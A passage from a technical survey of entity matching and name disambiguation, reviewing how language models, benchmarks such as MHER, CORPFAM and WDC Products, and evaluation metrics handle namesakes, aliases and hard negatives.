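In the last row, the difference between Shadow and Top has almost disappeared. Both scores are close to the 85% of snippets that human labellers found clear enough to decide, so ShadowLink may have little room left to separate the best systems. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and Polat and colleagues did not test a full-size commercial model.

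The language model does better with popular entities than with obscure ones, but the final scores are nearly equal because VERBALIZED finds a larger share of the obscure ones. VERBALIZED puts the right entity among its 16 candidates for 95.4% of Shadow mentions and 89.6% of Top mentions. Dividing the final scores by these figures suggests that the language model picks the right entity, when it is listed, about 88% of the time for Shadow and 95% for Top. After Wikipedia search, the same calculation gives 72% for Shadow and 85% for Top.

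Polat and colleagues saw the preference directly when they read 30 news cases on which their systems disagreed. In several football match reports, "England" meant the national team, but the model chose the country even though the team was on the list of candidates. The model had been instructed to ignore candidates that share the name but refer to something else.

The likely source is training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' estimates of entities' popularity follow how often the entities appear in the training text more closely than their popularity on Wikipedia. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) offers weaker evidence of a bias. It found a strong negative correlation between answering correctly and choosing a popular option, but much of that correlation is built into its multiple-choice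 questions, in which all three wrong options were more popular than the right one.

Simple name errors also still occur. *Beyond Similarity Search* (October 2026) compares systems that answer questions about companies, including one that translates questions into database queries. When asked about Monica Lozano, that system listed companies connected with Mariano and Santiago Lozano, who share only her surname.

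### Scoring a biography of two people

An evaluation method can confuse namesakes too. FActScore, a common measure of accuracy for long texts by language models, splits a text into short statements and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia:

FActScore = (statements that the source supports) / (all statements)

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, point out that a text can describe no real person even if each statement in it is true of someone. One of their examples is a biography of John Hemming that a language model wrote from retrieved Wikipedia passages. It opens with the explorer John Hemming, born in 1935, and continues with the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. A reader can't tell from the wording that the subject has changed. Each statement has support on the Wikipedia page of one Hemming or another, so the biography's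 FActScore is 100%.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the one Wikipedia entity that best fits each group and checks the group's statements against that entity's page alone. The Hemming biography reads as the life of one man, so all its statements form one group, and the best fit is the explorer. The school and the degree are not on the explorer's page, so they now count as errors. The score falls to 71%, as it would if 10 of 14 statements were about the explorer.

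To measure the difference, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists as ambiguous, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. They gave models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models from 2023.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the statements describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
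| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama beats Tulu on FActScore but loses to it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copies sentences from the passages, which makes each statement true, but is worse at keeping the people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate account of each person. An automatic version of D-FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 groups the statements, ranks the models in the same order but misses many cases where a model merges different people. It puts the gap between Llama's FActScore and D-FActScore at 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 when annotators group the statements.

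Popularity seems to have had little effect on these errors. When the passages covered several namesakes and a model wrote about only one, it chose the one with the most page views 45% to 55% of the time, roughly the rate expected from a random choice between two. *AmbigDocs* (2024) reports a related failure in question answering. Models that read documents about several entities with the same name often gave incomplete answers.

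### False merges in a generated knowledge base

Knowledge bases generated by language models can also merge entities that share a name. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski faced this problem in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (August 2026), where they built GPTKB 2.0 entirely from GPT-5.1's answers. They asked the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about each entity in the answers, and so on, until they had about 1.6 million entities and 38.4 million triples.

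Earlier projects of this kind mostly used the name as the identifier, so Munich the city and *Munich* the 2005 film became one node. GPTKB 2.0 gives every entity a number and a short description. Suppose the model produces the fact that *Munich* is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, receives this fact and the five existing entities with the most similar names, and checks whether "Munich" is one of them. If it finds no match, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity from the fact, and GPT-5-mini compares that description with those of existing entities that have exactly the same name. This last comparison matters for names like "Faculty of Law", which 309 entities share in the finished knowledge base.

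131,990 entities share 41,275 names. A version that identified entities by name would have merged them into 41,275 nodes, averaging about three entities each.

Hu and colleagues checked samples of the decisions by hand. Of 100 mentions the system had linked to an existing entity with the same name, two were false merges. All 100 sampled same-name pairs it had kept apart were different entities. When the names differed, 9 of 100 merges were false. In a smaller version that didn't compare descriptions, 5 of 100 entities that should have been new were merged into an existing entry. The 5% is a share of new entities and the 2% is a share of merges, so they can't be compared directly.

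By the time the system had explored 500,000 entities, it had linked about 5.8 million mentions to existing entries, so a 2% error rate would mean more than 100,000 false merges. The true rate is uncertain because the sample contained only 100 merges. It may be higher for ambiguous names, since many of the sampled merges probably involved well-known entities whose names no other prominent entity shares.

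## Language models deciding whether two names are one person

Sources on the Mongol world mention two people called Oghul Qaimish. Their names are spelled the same, so only their dates, relatives and political setting tell them apart. The pair is an item in MHER, a benchmark from *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in which language models decide whether two names from historical sources belong to one person.

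MHER covers 84 people, many of whom appear under different names in different languages and scripts. Its test set has 316 pairs of names, half of them matches. For 108 of these pairs, again half of them matches, the researchers wrote a short description for each name, based on a source for that name. A description might give dates, an office, relatives or a role in an event. For matches, the two descriptions had to come from independent sources.

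Five models judged the 108 pairs under four conditions. The name-only condition gave the two names with their languages and scripts. The source-grounded condition added the descriptions, and the context-only condition gave the descriptions without the names. The shuffled condition, which had three versions, attached other people's descriptions to the names, and the prompt included a notice of this. The models could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous", but "ambiguous" counted as wrong.

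| Accuracy (%) | Name-only | Context-only | Source-grounded | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32 | 87 | 100 | 14–17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 81 | 99 | 11–22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 93 | 99 | 1–5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20 | 94 | 100 | 49–50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75 | 94 | 88 | 57–64 |

The low name-only scores come mostly from abstention. GPT-5.6 Sol answered "ambiguous" for 95% of the pairs. It was right every time it chose "same" or "different" across all 316 test pairs. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, never abstained.

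The shuffled scores need the same caution, because a model that is told the descriptions are wrong and sensibly abstains scores close to zero. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that this condition does not test whether a model would detect misplaced evidence without being told.

Comparing texts also solves much of the source-grounded task. Counting the words that two descriptions share is 77% accurate, and comparing their vectors from a Google embedding model is 86% accurate, close to Qwen3-8B's 88%. A preliminary version of the benchmark reused one description for several mentions of a person, so duplicated text revealed matches. The researchers discarded that version and wrote new descriptions from separate sources.

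### Five pairs with identical names

Only five of the 108 pairs consist of different people with identical names. The five models got none of their 25 decisions on these pairs correct when they saw only the names. With the descriptions, they got 24 correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on the remaining one.

At least 17 of the 25 failures were abstentions, which are a reasonable response to two identical names and no other information. In the name-only condition, Luna, Sol and Gemini never gave a wrong "same" or "different" answer, so all 15 of their failures on these pairs were abstentions. Terra gave only three wrong answers on the whole set of 108, so at least two of its five failures were also abstentions. Qwen3-8B merged all five pairs.

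The result of 24 out of 25 is encouraging, but all five models judged the same five pairs, so these are not 25 independent trials. A model that judges only 55% of such pairs correctly would still get all five right about one time in twenty. The researchers also included a pair only if they could find good evidence for both names, which is often impossible in a real archive.

### Ten merges that the names caused

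Qwen3-8B was the only model that did worse with names and descriptions (the source-grounded condition) than with descriptions alone (the context-only condition). It made 13 errors with names included, all false merges, and it had judged ten of those pairs correctly from descriptions alone. Including the names also corrected three errors. The difference between ten new errors and three corrections is not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the overall drop could be chance.

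None of the ten merges involved identical names. Once it had the descriptions, Qwen3-8B was right about all five identical-name pairs and all seven pairs that the researchers had classed as close in spelling. Chen and Zhang read the model's explanations and traced five of the ten merges to an unsupported claim that one name was an alias or transliteration of the other. In four more, the explanation mentioned conflicting facts, such as different roles or dates, but the answer was still "same".

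A matcher that compares spelling would be unlikely to make these merges. A language model can treat two names that look different as versions of each other. Matching people across scripts requires this, but the model sometimes does it wrongly.

### Hiding names from language-model judges

Ravideshik and Kejriwal also tested how much language models rely on names when matching entities across knowledge graphs. They drew 500 true matches from each of three pairs of graphs, the third being two medical vocabularies, MeSH and SNOMED CT. Three models scored each match from 0 to 10, first with the names and then with the names anonymised. The table covers the scores for how likely the two entities were to be the same, and gives the share of matches whose score fell by more than two points after anonymisation.

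| Graphs | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia–Wikidata | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| DBpedia–YAGO | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| MeSH–SNOMED CT | 66.4% | 63.0% | 60.6% |

Names strongly affect the models' verdicts on medical concepts but hardly affect them on the DBpedia pairs. Ravideshik and Kejriwal think this is because the medical entries rarely appear in the models' training text. A simpler explanation is that the two medical vocabularies describe their concepts with different relations and share few attributes, so little remains to compare without the names. If so, a lower score is appropriate because the evidence is weaker.

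The small effect on the DBpedia pairs may be an underestimate, because the prompt also shows each entity's identifier, which contains the name in some versions of these datasets. The researchers removed identifiers in a separate run, so the anonymised prompts may still have included them.

This experiment can't show whether a shared name makes a judge accept a namesake, because all its pairs are true matches. The *Fast and the Furious* example shows that this can happen, but the main experiments used random non-matches. A comparison with human scores included 52 non-matches of four kinds, some with similar names, but its results aren't broken down by kind.

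Ravideshik and Kejriwal are mainly concerned with a different cue, the decision made by an alignment system. They usually show their judges this decision, "match" or "non-match", and have them score how well the evidence supports it. When they reversed the decision and changed nothing else, the score moved by more than two points for 53% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model, data and prompt. They note that this does not prove bias, because a good judge should also score a reversed decision differently.

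They do see a bias in another result, an AUROC often far below 0.5 for telling correct decisions from incorrect ones. The published figures suggest that this AUROC instead compares the judge's confidence on matches with its confidence on non-matches. For GPT-4o-mini on one set of DBpedia–Wikidata decisions, the published precision is 0.491 and the recall is 0.964. These values result if the judge approved 241 of 250 "match" decisions and all 250 "non-match" decisions, and only the "match" decisions counted as correct. But the non-matches were random pairs, so the judge was right to approve those decisions. An AUROC below 0.5 would then mean only that the judge was more confident about random non-matches than about matches.

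### True matches that a model refuses

In *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026), models get two names and no descriptions. The test has 601 matches from Wikidata, each linking a person's usual name to an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, such as Subhas Chandra Bose and Netaji. Both names exist in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. Each match has a corresponding non-match, nearly always with someone in the same occupation. For example, Lady Gaga is paired with Reese Witherspoon.

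The researchers ask the model whether two names refer to the same person, then subtract its score for "no" from its score for "yes". They count a difference above zero as accepting the match. They ask each question in three wordings and swap the answer letters, so that a model can't do well by favoring one letter.

Qwen2.5-7B made very few false merges but missed most matches. When asked in Marathi, it accepted 35.1% of matches in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. In a second test, with 374 of the same people and names in the Malayalam script, it accepted only 5.3% of matches and rejected nearly all non-matches. Its F1 there works out to about 0.10, far below the 0.67 from accepting every pair, even though its AUROC was 0.925.

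Both results are possible because almost all the scores, including those of true matches, were below zero. Lowering the threshold would mostly fix this problem, though it would not fix BERT-INT's scores for namesakes.

Other models make the opposite error. The table shows results for Marathi questions with both names in Devanagari. F1 is calculated from the two rates.

| Model | Matches accepted | Non-matches rejected | F1 |
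|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5% | 99.8% | 0.16 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14.3% | 99.2% | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.8% | 25.2% | 0.69 |
| Sarvam-M-24B | 75.2% | 65.6% | 0.72 |

Gemma's F1 is more than four times Qwen's, but Gemma gets it by accepting nearly everything, and it barely beats the always-yes baseline.

### What one added constant recovers

To find out how much of Qwen's failure comes from the threshold, Gopal and colleagues added a constant to all its scores, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. They chose the constant on validation data and tested it on 120 other people. For comparison, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, at the second name. They trained it only on names in Latin letters and tested it on names in Devanagari.

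Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matches accepted and the share of non-matches rejected. Always answering yes gives 0.5.

| Decision rule, Marathi | Matches accepted | Non-matches accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B unchanged | 5.8% | 0.8% | 0.525 |
| With the constant added | 80.8% | 5.0% | 0.879 |
| Probe | 88.3% | 1.7% | 0.933 |

The constant recovers (0.879 − 0.525)/(0.933 − 0.525), or 87%, of the gap between the model and the probe. Most of the information the probe uses therefore reaches the model's own output score, and the model answers wrongly mainly because zero is a bad threshold. The probe still scores 0.054 higher, and Qwen's AUROC is lower for Devanagari than for Latin names, so the threshold doesn't explain all of the errors.

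The researchers also added a fixed vector to the model's internal states at the second name in six middle layers. This raised acceptance of Marathi matches from 6.5% to 33.5%, while the model still rejected 98.5% of non-matches. A constant chosen to limit false merges raised acceptance to 31.2%, so the vector also seems to work mainly by shifting the threshold.

### A name matcher as good as the probe

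The probe's high score does not by itself show that Qwen2.5-7B has stored which names belong to the same person, because Gopal and colleagues scored slightly higher with a classifier using only the two Devanagari strings. The classifier has five features: string similarity, the number of shared words, the number of shared characters, the difference in length, and whether the last words agree. Its balanced accuracy was 0.933, compared with 0.925 for a probe of the model's state at the question mark. Its AUROC was 0.970, compared with 0.952 for Qwen's own scores on the same people.

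The string classifier did so well because most matching pairs are a longer and a shorter version of the same name, while the non-matching pairs share an occupation but have differently spelled names. A name matcher can easily reject these, though they are hard for a system that compares occupations.

The researchers then rebuilt the negatives so that their names were closer in similarity to those of the matches, and retrained both classifiers. The string classifier fell to 0.796, while the probe still scored 0.908, a difference of 0.112 (95% interval 0.067 to 0.163). The probe correctly classified about 65% of the 49 pairs that the string classifier now got wrong, so it must use information beyond the five string features.

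The control is only partial, because the researchers could match name similarity to within 0.05 for just 25 of the 120 test items. When a true pair is a short name and its full version, hardly any unrelated person has an equally similar name, so those 25 items are mostly pairs whose true names are not much alike. The string classifier still scores 0.796, far above 0.5, so spelling still separates many of the pairs. The probe might score lower on a test where spelling gave no help.

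A check on the 144 tightly matched items in the whole dataset gives some further support. The new negatives lowered the string classifier's AUROC from 0.800 to 0.680, but Qwen's AUROC in Devanagari barely changed, from 0.755 to 0.753. Qwen's scores apparently don't depend much on how similar the negatives' names are. This doesn't prove that Qwen recalls who the people are, because, as Gopal and colleagues note, finer spelling patterns or the familiarity of a name could produce the same result.

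They also ran the test on 600 invented people. With questions in English and names in Latin letters, Qwen accepted 25.9% of the matching pairs for invented people, compared with 56.3% for real people. Familiarity with real people would explain this drop, but so would a general shift toward answering no, since Qwen also rejected nearly every non-matching pair for invented people.

### Where a model's layers separate namesakes

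In the tests with descriptions, models had to use the words around a name to separate namesakes. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) shows at which layers this separation appears. The researchers used the training texts of ZELDA, an entity linking collection, and five older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B. For each mention of an entity, they recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of the name. They gave the model each sentence twice so that, on the second reading, the vector could also reflect words after the name.

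They then drew a cluster around each entity's average vector and computed an F1 from precision (the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to the entity) and recall (the share of the entity's vectors that fall inside the cluster). The final score, which they call AUC but which is not an AUROC, summarises this F1 over names of increasing ambiguity.

Llama-2 7B's score on ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 but had separated by layer 8. Layer 0 comes before the model has combined a word with its sentence, so comparing vectors there is much like comparing names.

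The same layers also bring together different names for one entity. The score for this rose from 0.30 to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell in later layers, possibly because those layers prepare the next-word prediction. Very different names were still a problem. Llama-2 7B had an F1 of only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

These scores show what someone could extract from the vectors, which may be more than the model uses. Before clustering, Sakata and colleagues reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions, using the correct entity labels to find the directions that best separate entities. They tested only English text.

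To see whether a model can use such a vector, they inserted one into a question that asked Llama-2 13B which of two entities the vector referred to. The model was right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It tended to be right more often about entities with better separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18. The choices in their example, San Diego and San Francisco, have different names, so a vector that encoded little more than the name could be enough to answer correctly.

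## Company and product records with graded negatives

Blue Aerospace LLC belongs to HEICO Corp, but the link isn't apparent from their names. A buyer who wants to know how much it spends with HEICO has to find such links among tens of thousands of supplier records. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) turns this task into a benchmark called CORPFAM, which groups negatives by how they were chosen and positives by how easily the link can be inferred from the names.

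### Blocking

Gupta's full list has 114,230 companies, which make about 6.5 billion possible pairs. That is too many for any matcher to compare, so a program first runs a fast step called blocking, which selects the pairs worth comparing. Token blocking, for example, selects every pair of records that share a distinctive word. *SC-Block* (Brinkmann, Shraga and Bizer, 2023) explains that a stricter blocker leaves the matcher fewer pairs to compare but discards more true matches, which the matcher then cannot find.

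Blocking also determines which negatives the matcher has to reject. It removes nearly all the pairs that a random draw would produce and keeps those that look alike. *BEACON* (Pulsone, Shraga and Goren, 2026) gives the example of two New York Yankees caps by New Era, one a 39Thirty and the other a 9Fifty. A test with random negatives therefore mostly uses pairs that the blocker would already have removed. The negatives that remain after blocking can still outnumber the matches by up to 100 to 1, according to *Bridging the Gap between Reality and Ideality of Entity Matching* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022).

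### Three kinds of negative

A positive pair in CORPFAM consists of two different companies, a supplier and its ultimate parent. The links come from 6.6 million US federal contract records from fiscal year 2025, in which suppliers report their own parents. Of the suppliers that report a parent, 86% name themselves. Gupta removed these and some evidently wrong families, leaving 13,716 positives.

Each positive has three negatives, and every negative pairs a supplier with the parent of another family. Gupta chose some of these parents at random, some because they share a blocking key with the supplier, and some because they share a distinctive word with it. Words like "Holdings" and "International" don't count as distinctive.

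The table shows the percentage of each kind of negative that three matchers wrongly accept. The trigram matcher cuts names into overlapping runs of three characters, gives rare runs more weight and compares the weighted runs. MiniLM is a small neural network that turns each name into a vector.

| Negatives | Identical names | Character trigrams | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
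| Same block | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Shared distinctive word | 1.0 | 4.6 | 6.5 |

With random negatives alone, the trigram matcher's precision would be almost 100%. With all three kinds of negatives it is 89.6%, and in real use it would probably be much lower. On the full list, token blocking selects 1.53 million pairs, which include about 9,400 of the true links. If the matcher wrongly accepted 3.2% of the rest, it would propose about 49,000 false links, and its precision would be at most 16%. This estimate is somewhat harsh, because some of those pairs are two subsidiaries of one parent, which CORPFAM doesn't count as a link.

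Hardly any of the negatives have identical names. The first column of the table implies a name overlap rate of about 0.5% for negatives, compared with 55% for positives. CORPFAM therefore reveals little about how a matcher handles different entities with the same name, unlike the entity alignment tests with same-name negatives. It exposes reliance on names through its positives instead.

### Recall by name visibility

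Gupta divides the pairs into three strata. In the identical stratum, the names are the same once case, punctuation and spacing are ignored. Names in the visible stratum differ but share a distinctive word, while names in the invisible stratum share none. The strata contain 7,541, 2,953 and 3,222 positives, respectively. The table gives recall in percent on the test set. Each matcher uses the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data.

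| Matcher | Identical | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical names | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Overlap of distinctive words | 99.2 | 43.5 | 0.0 |
| Character trigrams | 100.0 | 49.9 | 4.2 |
| MiniLM | 100.0 | 64.3 | 4.7 |
| Accept every pair | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The trigram matcher misses half of the visible links and nearly all of the invisible ones, yet its overall F1 is 76.8 on Gupta's scale of 0 to 100. Exact name comparison would score about 70, based on its precision and recall, so most of the 76.8 comes from links that need no matcher. Buyers most need help with the invisible links because these include acquired companies that still trade under their old names.

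Comparing F1 between the strata would be misleading because their shares of positives differ so much. By the formula for the always-yes baseline, 2p/(1 + p), accepting every pair gives these scores:

| Stratum | Positives in test set | F1, accept every pair | F1, character trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 97.3% | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Visible | 10.2% | 18.5 | 56.3 |
| Invisible | 16.9% | 29.0 | 8.0 |

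The trigram matcher has its highest F1 on identical names, but there it beats a baseline that always answers yes by only 0.1. On the visible stratum, it beats that baseline by 37.8. The invisible stratum combines the hardest positives with the easiest negatives, because random negatives almost always fall into it and negatives with a shared distinctive word cannot.

Recall avoids both problems because it uses only the positives. The last row of the recall table shows that it has its own weakness, so Gupta also reports precision for the whole test. Recall also depends on the threshold, and the thresholds here suit a test in which more than half the positives have identical names. A lower threshold would find more invisible links but also more false ones, so trigrams could score higher than 4.2% at a different setting.

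### The address shortcut

In an early version of CORPFAM, a supervised model reached an F1 of 88 on the invisible stratum. Gupta initially took this as the paper's positive result.

The negatives in that version paired two suppliers, while the positives paired a supplier with a parent. Many parents are holding companies that never win contracts, so the contract data has no address for them, but it usually has one for each supplier. The model could therefore separate the classes by checking whether both records had an address, without learning who owned whom.

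Gupta fixed this by pairing every supplier in a negative with a parent, as in the positives. Missing addresses are now about equally common in both classes. Another passage in the paper attributes the score of 88 to the share of positives instead, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed to it.

This shortcut did not depend on name similarity, so harder negatives of the same form would not have removed it. A matcher could still have rejected any pair of suppliers because both were suppliers, however similar their names were. Benchmarks for other relations between different kinds of things, such as a film and its director, could have the same fault if their negatives pair two things of the same kind.

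### Links that no blocker proposes

Gupta ran seven blocking methods on the full list of companies. For six of them, the table gives the percentage of true links that the method passes on to a matcher.

| Blocking method | Pairs selected | Identical | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared distinctive word | 1.53 million | 92.2 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Shared run of four characters | 9.02 million | 97.8 | 78.8 | 2.8 |
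| Neighbours in alphabetical order | 2.17 million | 99.9 | 73.5 | 2.1 |
| Similar sound | 0.41 million | 97.3 | 36.0 | 0.3 |
| Same postcode or city | 0.13 million | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Nearest MiniLM vectors | 1.76 million | 99.9 | 78.7 | 2.9 |
| All seven methods together | 13.07 million | 100.0 | 91.0 | 6.8 |

Even combined, the methods miss 93.2% of the invisible links, and a better matcher can't recover them. Gupta concludes that progress has to come from blocking that uses outside evidence, such as filings that list a company's subsidiaries.

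Selecting more pairs risks adding false links, and one false link is enough to merge two families. In a separate experiment, Gupta grouped suppliers into whole families, first with token blocking and then with every pair in the test set. Removing the blocker raised pairwise F1 from 32.2 to 39.4, but the share of families recovered exactly fell from 16.6% to 14.9%. That drop is about three of the 181 test families, which is too few to show that blocking helps. It does show that a higher pairwise F1 need not produce a better grouping.

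### Is the result circular?

The invisible stratum consists of names with no distinctive word in common, so exact comparison, word overlap and token blocking score zero there by definition, as Gupta accepts. The other methods could have succeeded, because MiniLM can place differently worded names close together and blocking by postcode ignores names.

Real matching systems use more than names, so Gupta trained a simple classifier on addresses, phone numbers and similar fields. On the invisible stratum it had an F1 of 59.9, compared with 59.4 for accepting every pair. This test could use only 822 pairs, 7.5% of the test set, because the rest lacked these fields on at least one side. Even when both sides of an invisible link had an address, the addresses were the same in only 10% of cases.

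Another possible explanation is that the invisible links are mistakes in the register. To check, Gupta compared 1,575 links with Exhibit 21, the list of subsidiaries that US-listed companies file with their annual reports. The filings confirmed 64.2% of the invisible links, including Aerojet Rocketdyne's link to L3Harris Technologies. When Gupta repeated the check with another company's list or with a different document from the right company, the rate was between 0.2% and 5.8%. The unconfirmed links aren't necessarily wrong, because companies may leave minor subsidiaries off the list.

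Some registered links are certainly wrong, such as those that list one moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management entities. Gupta tried a rule that flagged families whose names didn't resemble their parent's, but it would also have removed Berkshire Hathaway and built the name shortcut into the labels. Gupta instead reviewed 28 large families by hand and excluded eight. Most of the removed links were invisible, which could have made the test look harder or easier than it should. Without the exclusions, the best recall on invisible links was even lower, at 0.9%.

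These checks support the claim that most invisible links are real and that the records contain little evidence for them. They don't show that every matcher would fail, because the five matchers compared are simple and Gupta did not test whether a large language model could use its training data to link Blue Aerospace to its owner, HEICO. Such a model might identify the link if given both names, but a blocker would first have to select the pair.

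### Products and corner cases

Product-matching researchers call difficult pairs corner cases. *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023) defines them as pairs that resemble the opposite class. Corner cases can be non-matches with very similar wording, like the two Yankees caps, or matches with very different wording.

*WDC Products* (Peeters, Der and Bizer, 2023) is a benchmark with an adjustable share of corner cases. It contains 11,715 offers for 2,162 products from 3,259 online shops. Many shops publish a manufacturer's part number or a trade item number with each offer, so the builders could group offers by product without judging their wording.

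Each version starts from a set of 500 products. For the 80% version, the builders picked a random product from a group of similar ones, such as hard drives from one maker, and added the four others using a similarity measure to find close matches. They repeated this until they had 400 products, then drew the last 100 at random. The percentage is the share of products with close lookalikes, not of pairs. The builders also varied the similarity measure at random, since negatives chosen by a single measure might be hard only for matchers that rely on it.

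The share of corner cases can be 20%, 50% or 80%. The amount of training data and the share of test products absent from it also vary, which gives 27 variants. The best F1 scores in the original evaluation ranged from 0.64 to 0.89.

Pulsone and colleagues tested newer matchers on this benchmark in 2026. Their system, BEACON, trains one matcher per product category and adds useful training pairs from other categories. The table gives F1 when half the test products are new, averaged over categories and weighted by category size. In the first three rows, each category's matcher uses 10,000 labelled pairs, while the two language models get no training on this benchmark.

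| Matcher | 20% corner cases | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.729 |
| Trained on one category | 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.716 |
| Trained on random pairs from all categories | 0.780 | 0.729 | 0.710 |
| Jellyfish | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.645 | 0.595 | 0.571 |

About 18% of the test pairs are positive, so accepting every pair would give an F1 of about 0.30. All five matchers score well above that, even with 80% corner cases. Seeing corner cases in training may help the trained matchers. Product offers also often include details, such as a model number, that show whether two offers are for the same product.

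Most of the table gives little support to Pulsone and colleagues' suggestion that language models may cope better with corner cases. They base it on Jellyfish, which scored slightly higher with 50% corner cases than with 20%. But Jellyfish lost 0.053 between 50% and 80%, and Llama lost 0.074 over the whole range, the same as BEACON. Jellyfish is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on data tasks, and both are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

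Matchers have about as much trouble with new products as with similar ones. With corner cases fixed at 50%, BEACON's F1 fell from 0.783 when training covered all the test products to 0.717 when it covered none. Wang and colleagues found a larger effect on offers from a Chinese shopping site, where Ditto, a matcher built on a pretrained language model, had an F1 of 0.931 on records it had seen in training and 0.678 on products it had never seen. A matcher can evidently learn to recognise particular products, which doesn't help it match new ones.

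Lookalikes also occur without special selection. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) describes two retail catalogues with many "brand collisions", where products from competing makers share most of the words in their titles.

### A test of linearity

A benchmark's builders can check for easy negatives before anyone trains a matcher. Papadakis, Christen and Kirielle (2023), in *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms*, measure how well a single threshold on word overlap separates matches from non-matches. For each pair, they collect the distinct words in all fields of the two records. If A and B are these two sets of words, the overlap is either of the following:

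cosine = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They then try every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and keep the highest F1, which they call the degree of linearity. Because the calculation uses all the labels, including those of the test set, it measures how easy the data are and isn't a fair score for a matcher.

Two pairs from Pulsone and colleagues show what makes a dataset hard by this measure. Two different products, "Cap New Era NY Yankees 39Thirty Cap" and "Cap New Era NY Yankees MLB 9Fifty Cap", share five of eight distinct words, for a Jaccard score of 0.63. Two listings of the same product, "TP LINK 20000mAh Power Bank" and "Power Bank TP-LINK TL-PB20000", share only two of seven, for a score of 0.29. Any threshold low enough to match the power banks therefore also matches the caps.

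Pairs like these are evidently uncommon in many benchmarks. On six of 13 popular datasets, the degree of linearity was above 0.8 with both measures, and on three it was above 0.9. Nearly all neural matchers get a perfect F1 on the easiest dataset, which matches restaurants between the Fodor's and Zagat guides.

Papadakis and colleagues also compared neural and other complex matchers with simple ones that learn a single threshold. They count a dataset as challenging only if the best complex matcher beats the best simple one by more than 0.05 in F1 and still falls more than 0.05 short of a perfect score. Only four of the 13 datasets qualified, all of them product datasets: Abt–Buy, Amazon–Google and two versions of Walmart–Amazon. Some of the others were excluded because a complex matcher came within 0.05 of a perfect score. On a noisy version of iTunes–Amazon, for example, the best simple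 matcher had an F1 of 0.64 and the best neural matcher 0.98.

The choice of negatives seems to explain part of this. Most of the datasets have no record of how their builders selected the pairs, so Papadakis and colleagues rebuilt several with a documented blocker, tuned to keep at least about 90% of the matches. In the rebuilt version of DBLP–ACM, a collection of research papers, 95.3% of the selected pairs were matches, compared with 18% in the established version. The established version must therefore contain many obvious non-matches that the blocker would have removed. On the rebuilt version, a matcher that accepts every pair gets an F1 of 0.98.

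Blocking produces more realistic negatives, but rebuilding the product datasets with it made only some of them harder. In Walmart–Amazon, the share of matches fell from 9.4% to 1.8%, and the best F1 in the experiments fell from 0.85 to 0.72. In Abt–Buy, the share of matches fell from 10.7% to 2.9%, but the best F1 rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.91.

A high degree of linearity shows that a simple rule is enough to pass, but not that a particular matcher uses it. Shortcuts can still exist when the degree is low. The early version of CORPFAM could have had a low score because word overlap doesn't register whether an address is missing. Its invisible links would also look hard by this measure, but they are hard because the records mostly lack the information needed to identify them.

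Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Scale and Generation*, 2026) used these findings to choose datasets for comparing matchers based on Qwen3 language models. They left out datasets that are nearly linearly separable but kept DBLP–Scholar, which Papadakis and colleagues had rated as easy. They also included WDC Products with 20% and 80% corner cases. In 1,215 training runs with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the larger models did not consistently match better. When the features of matches or non-matches changed between training and testing, larger models could rely more on shortcuts, which lowered their precision and F1.

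## Sentence pairs and documents that share words

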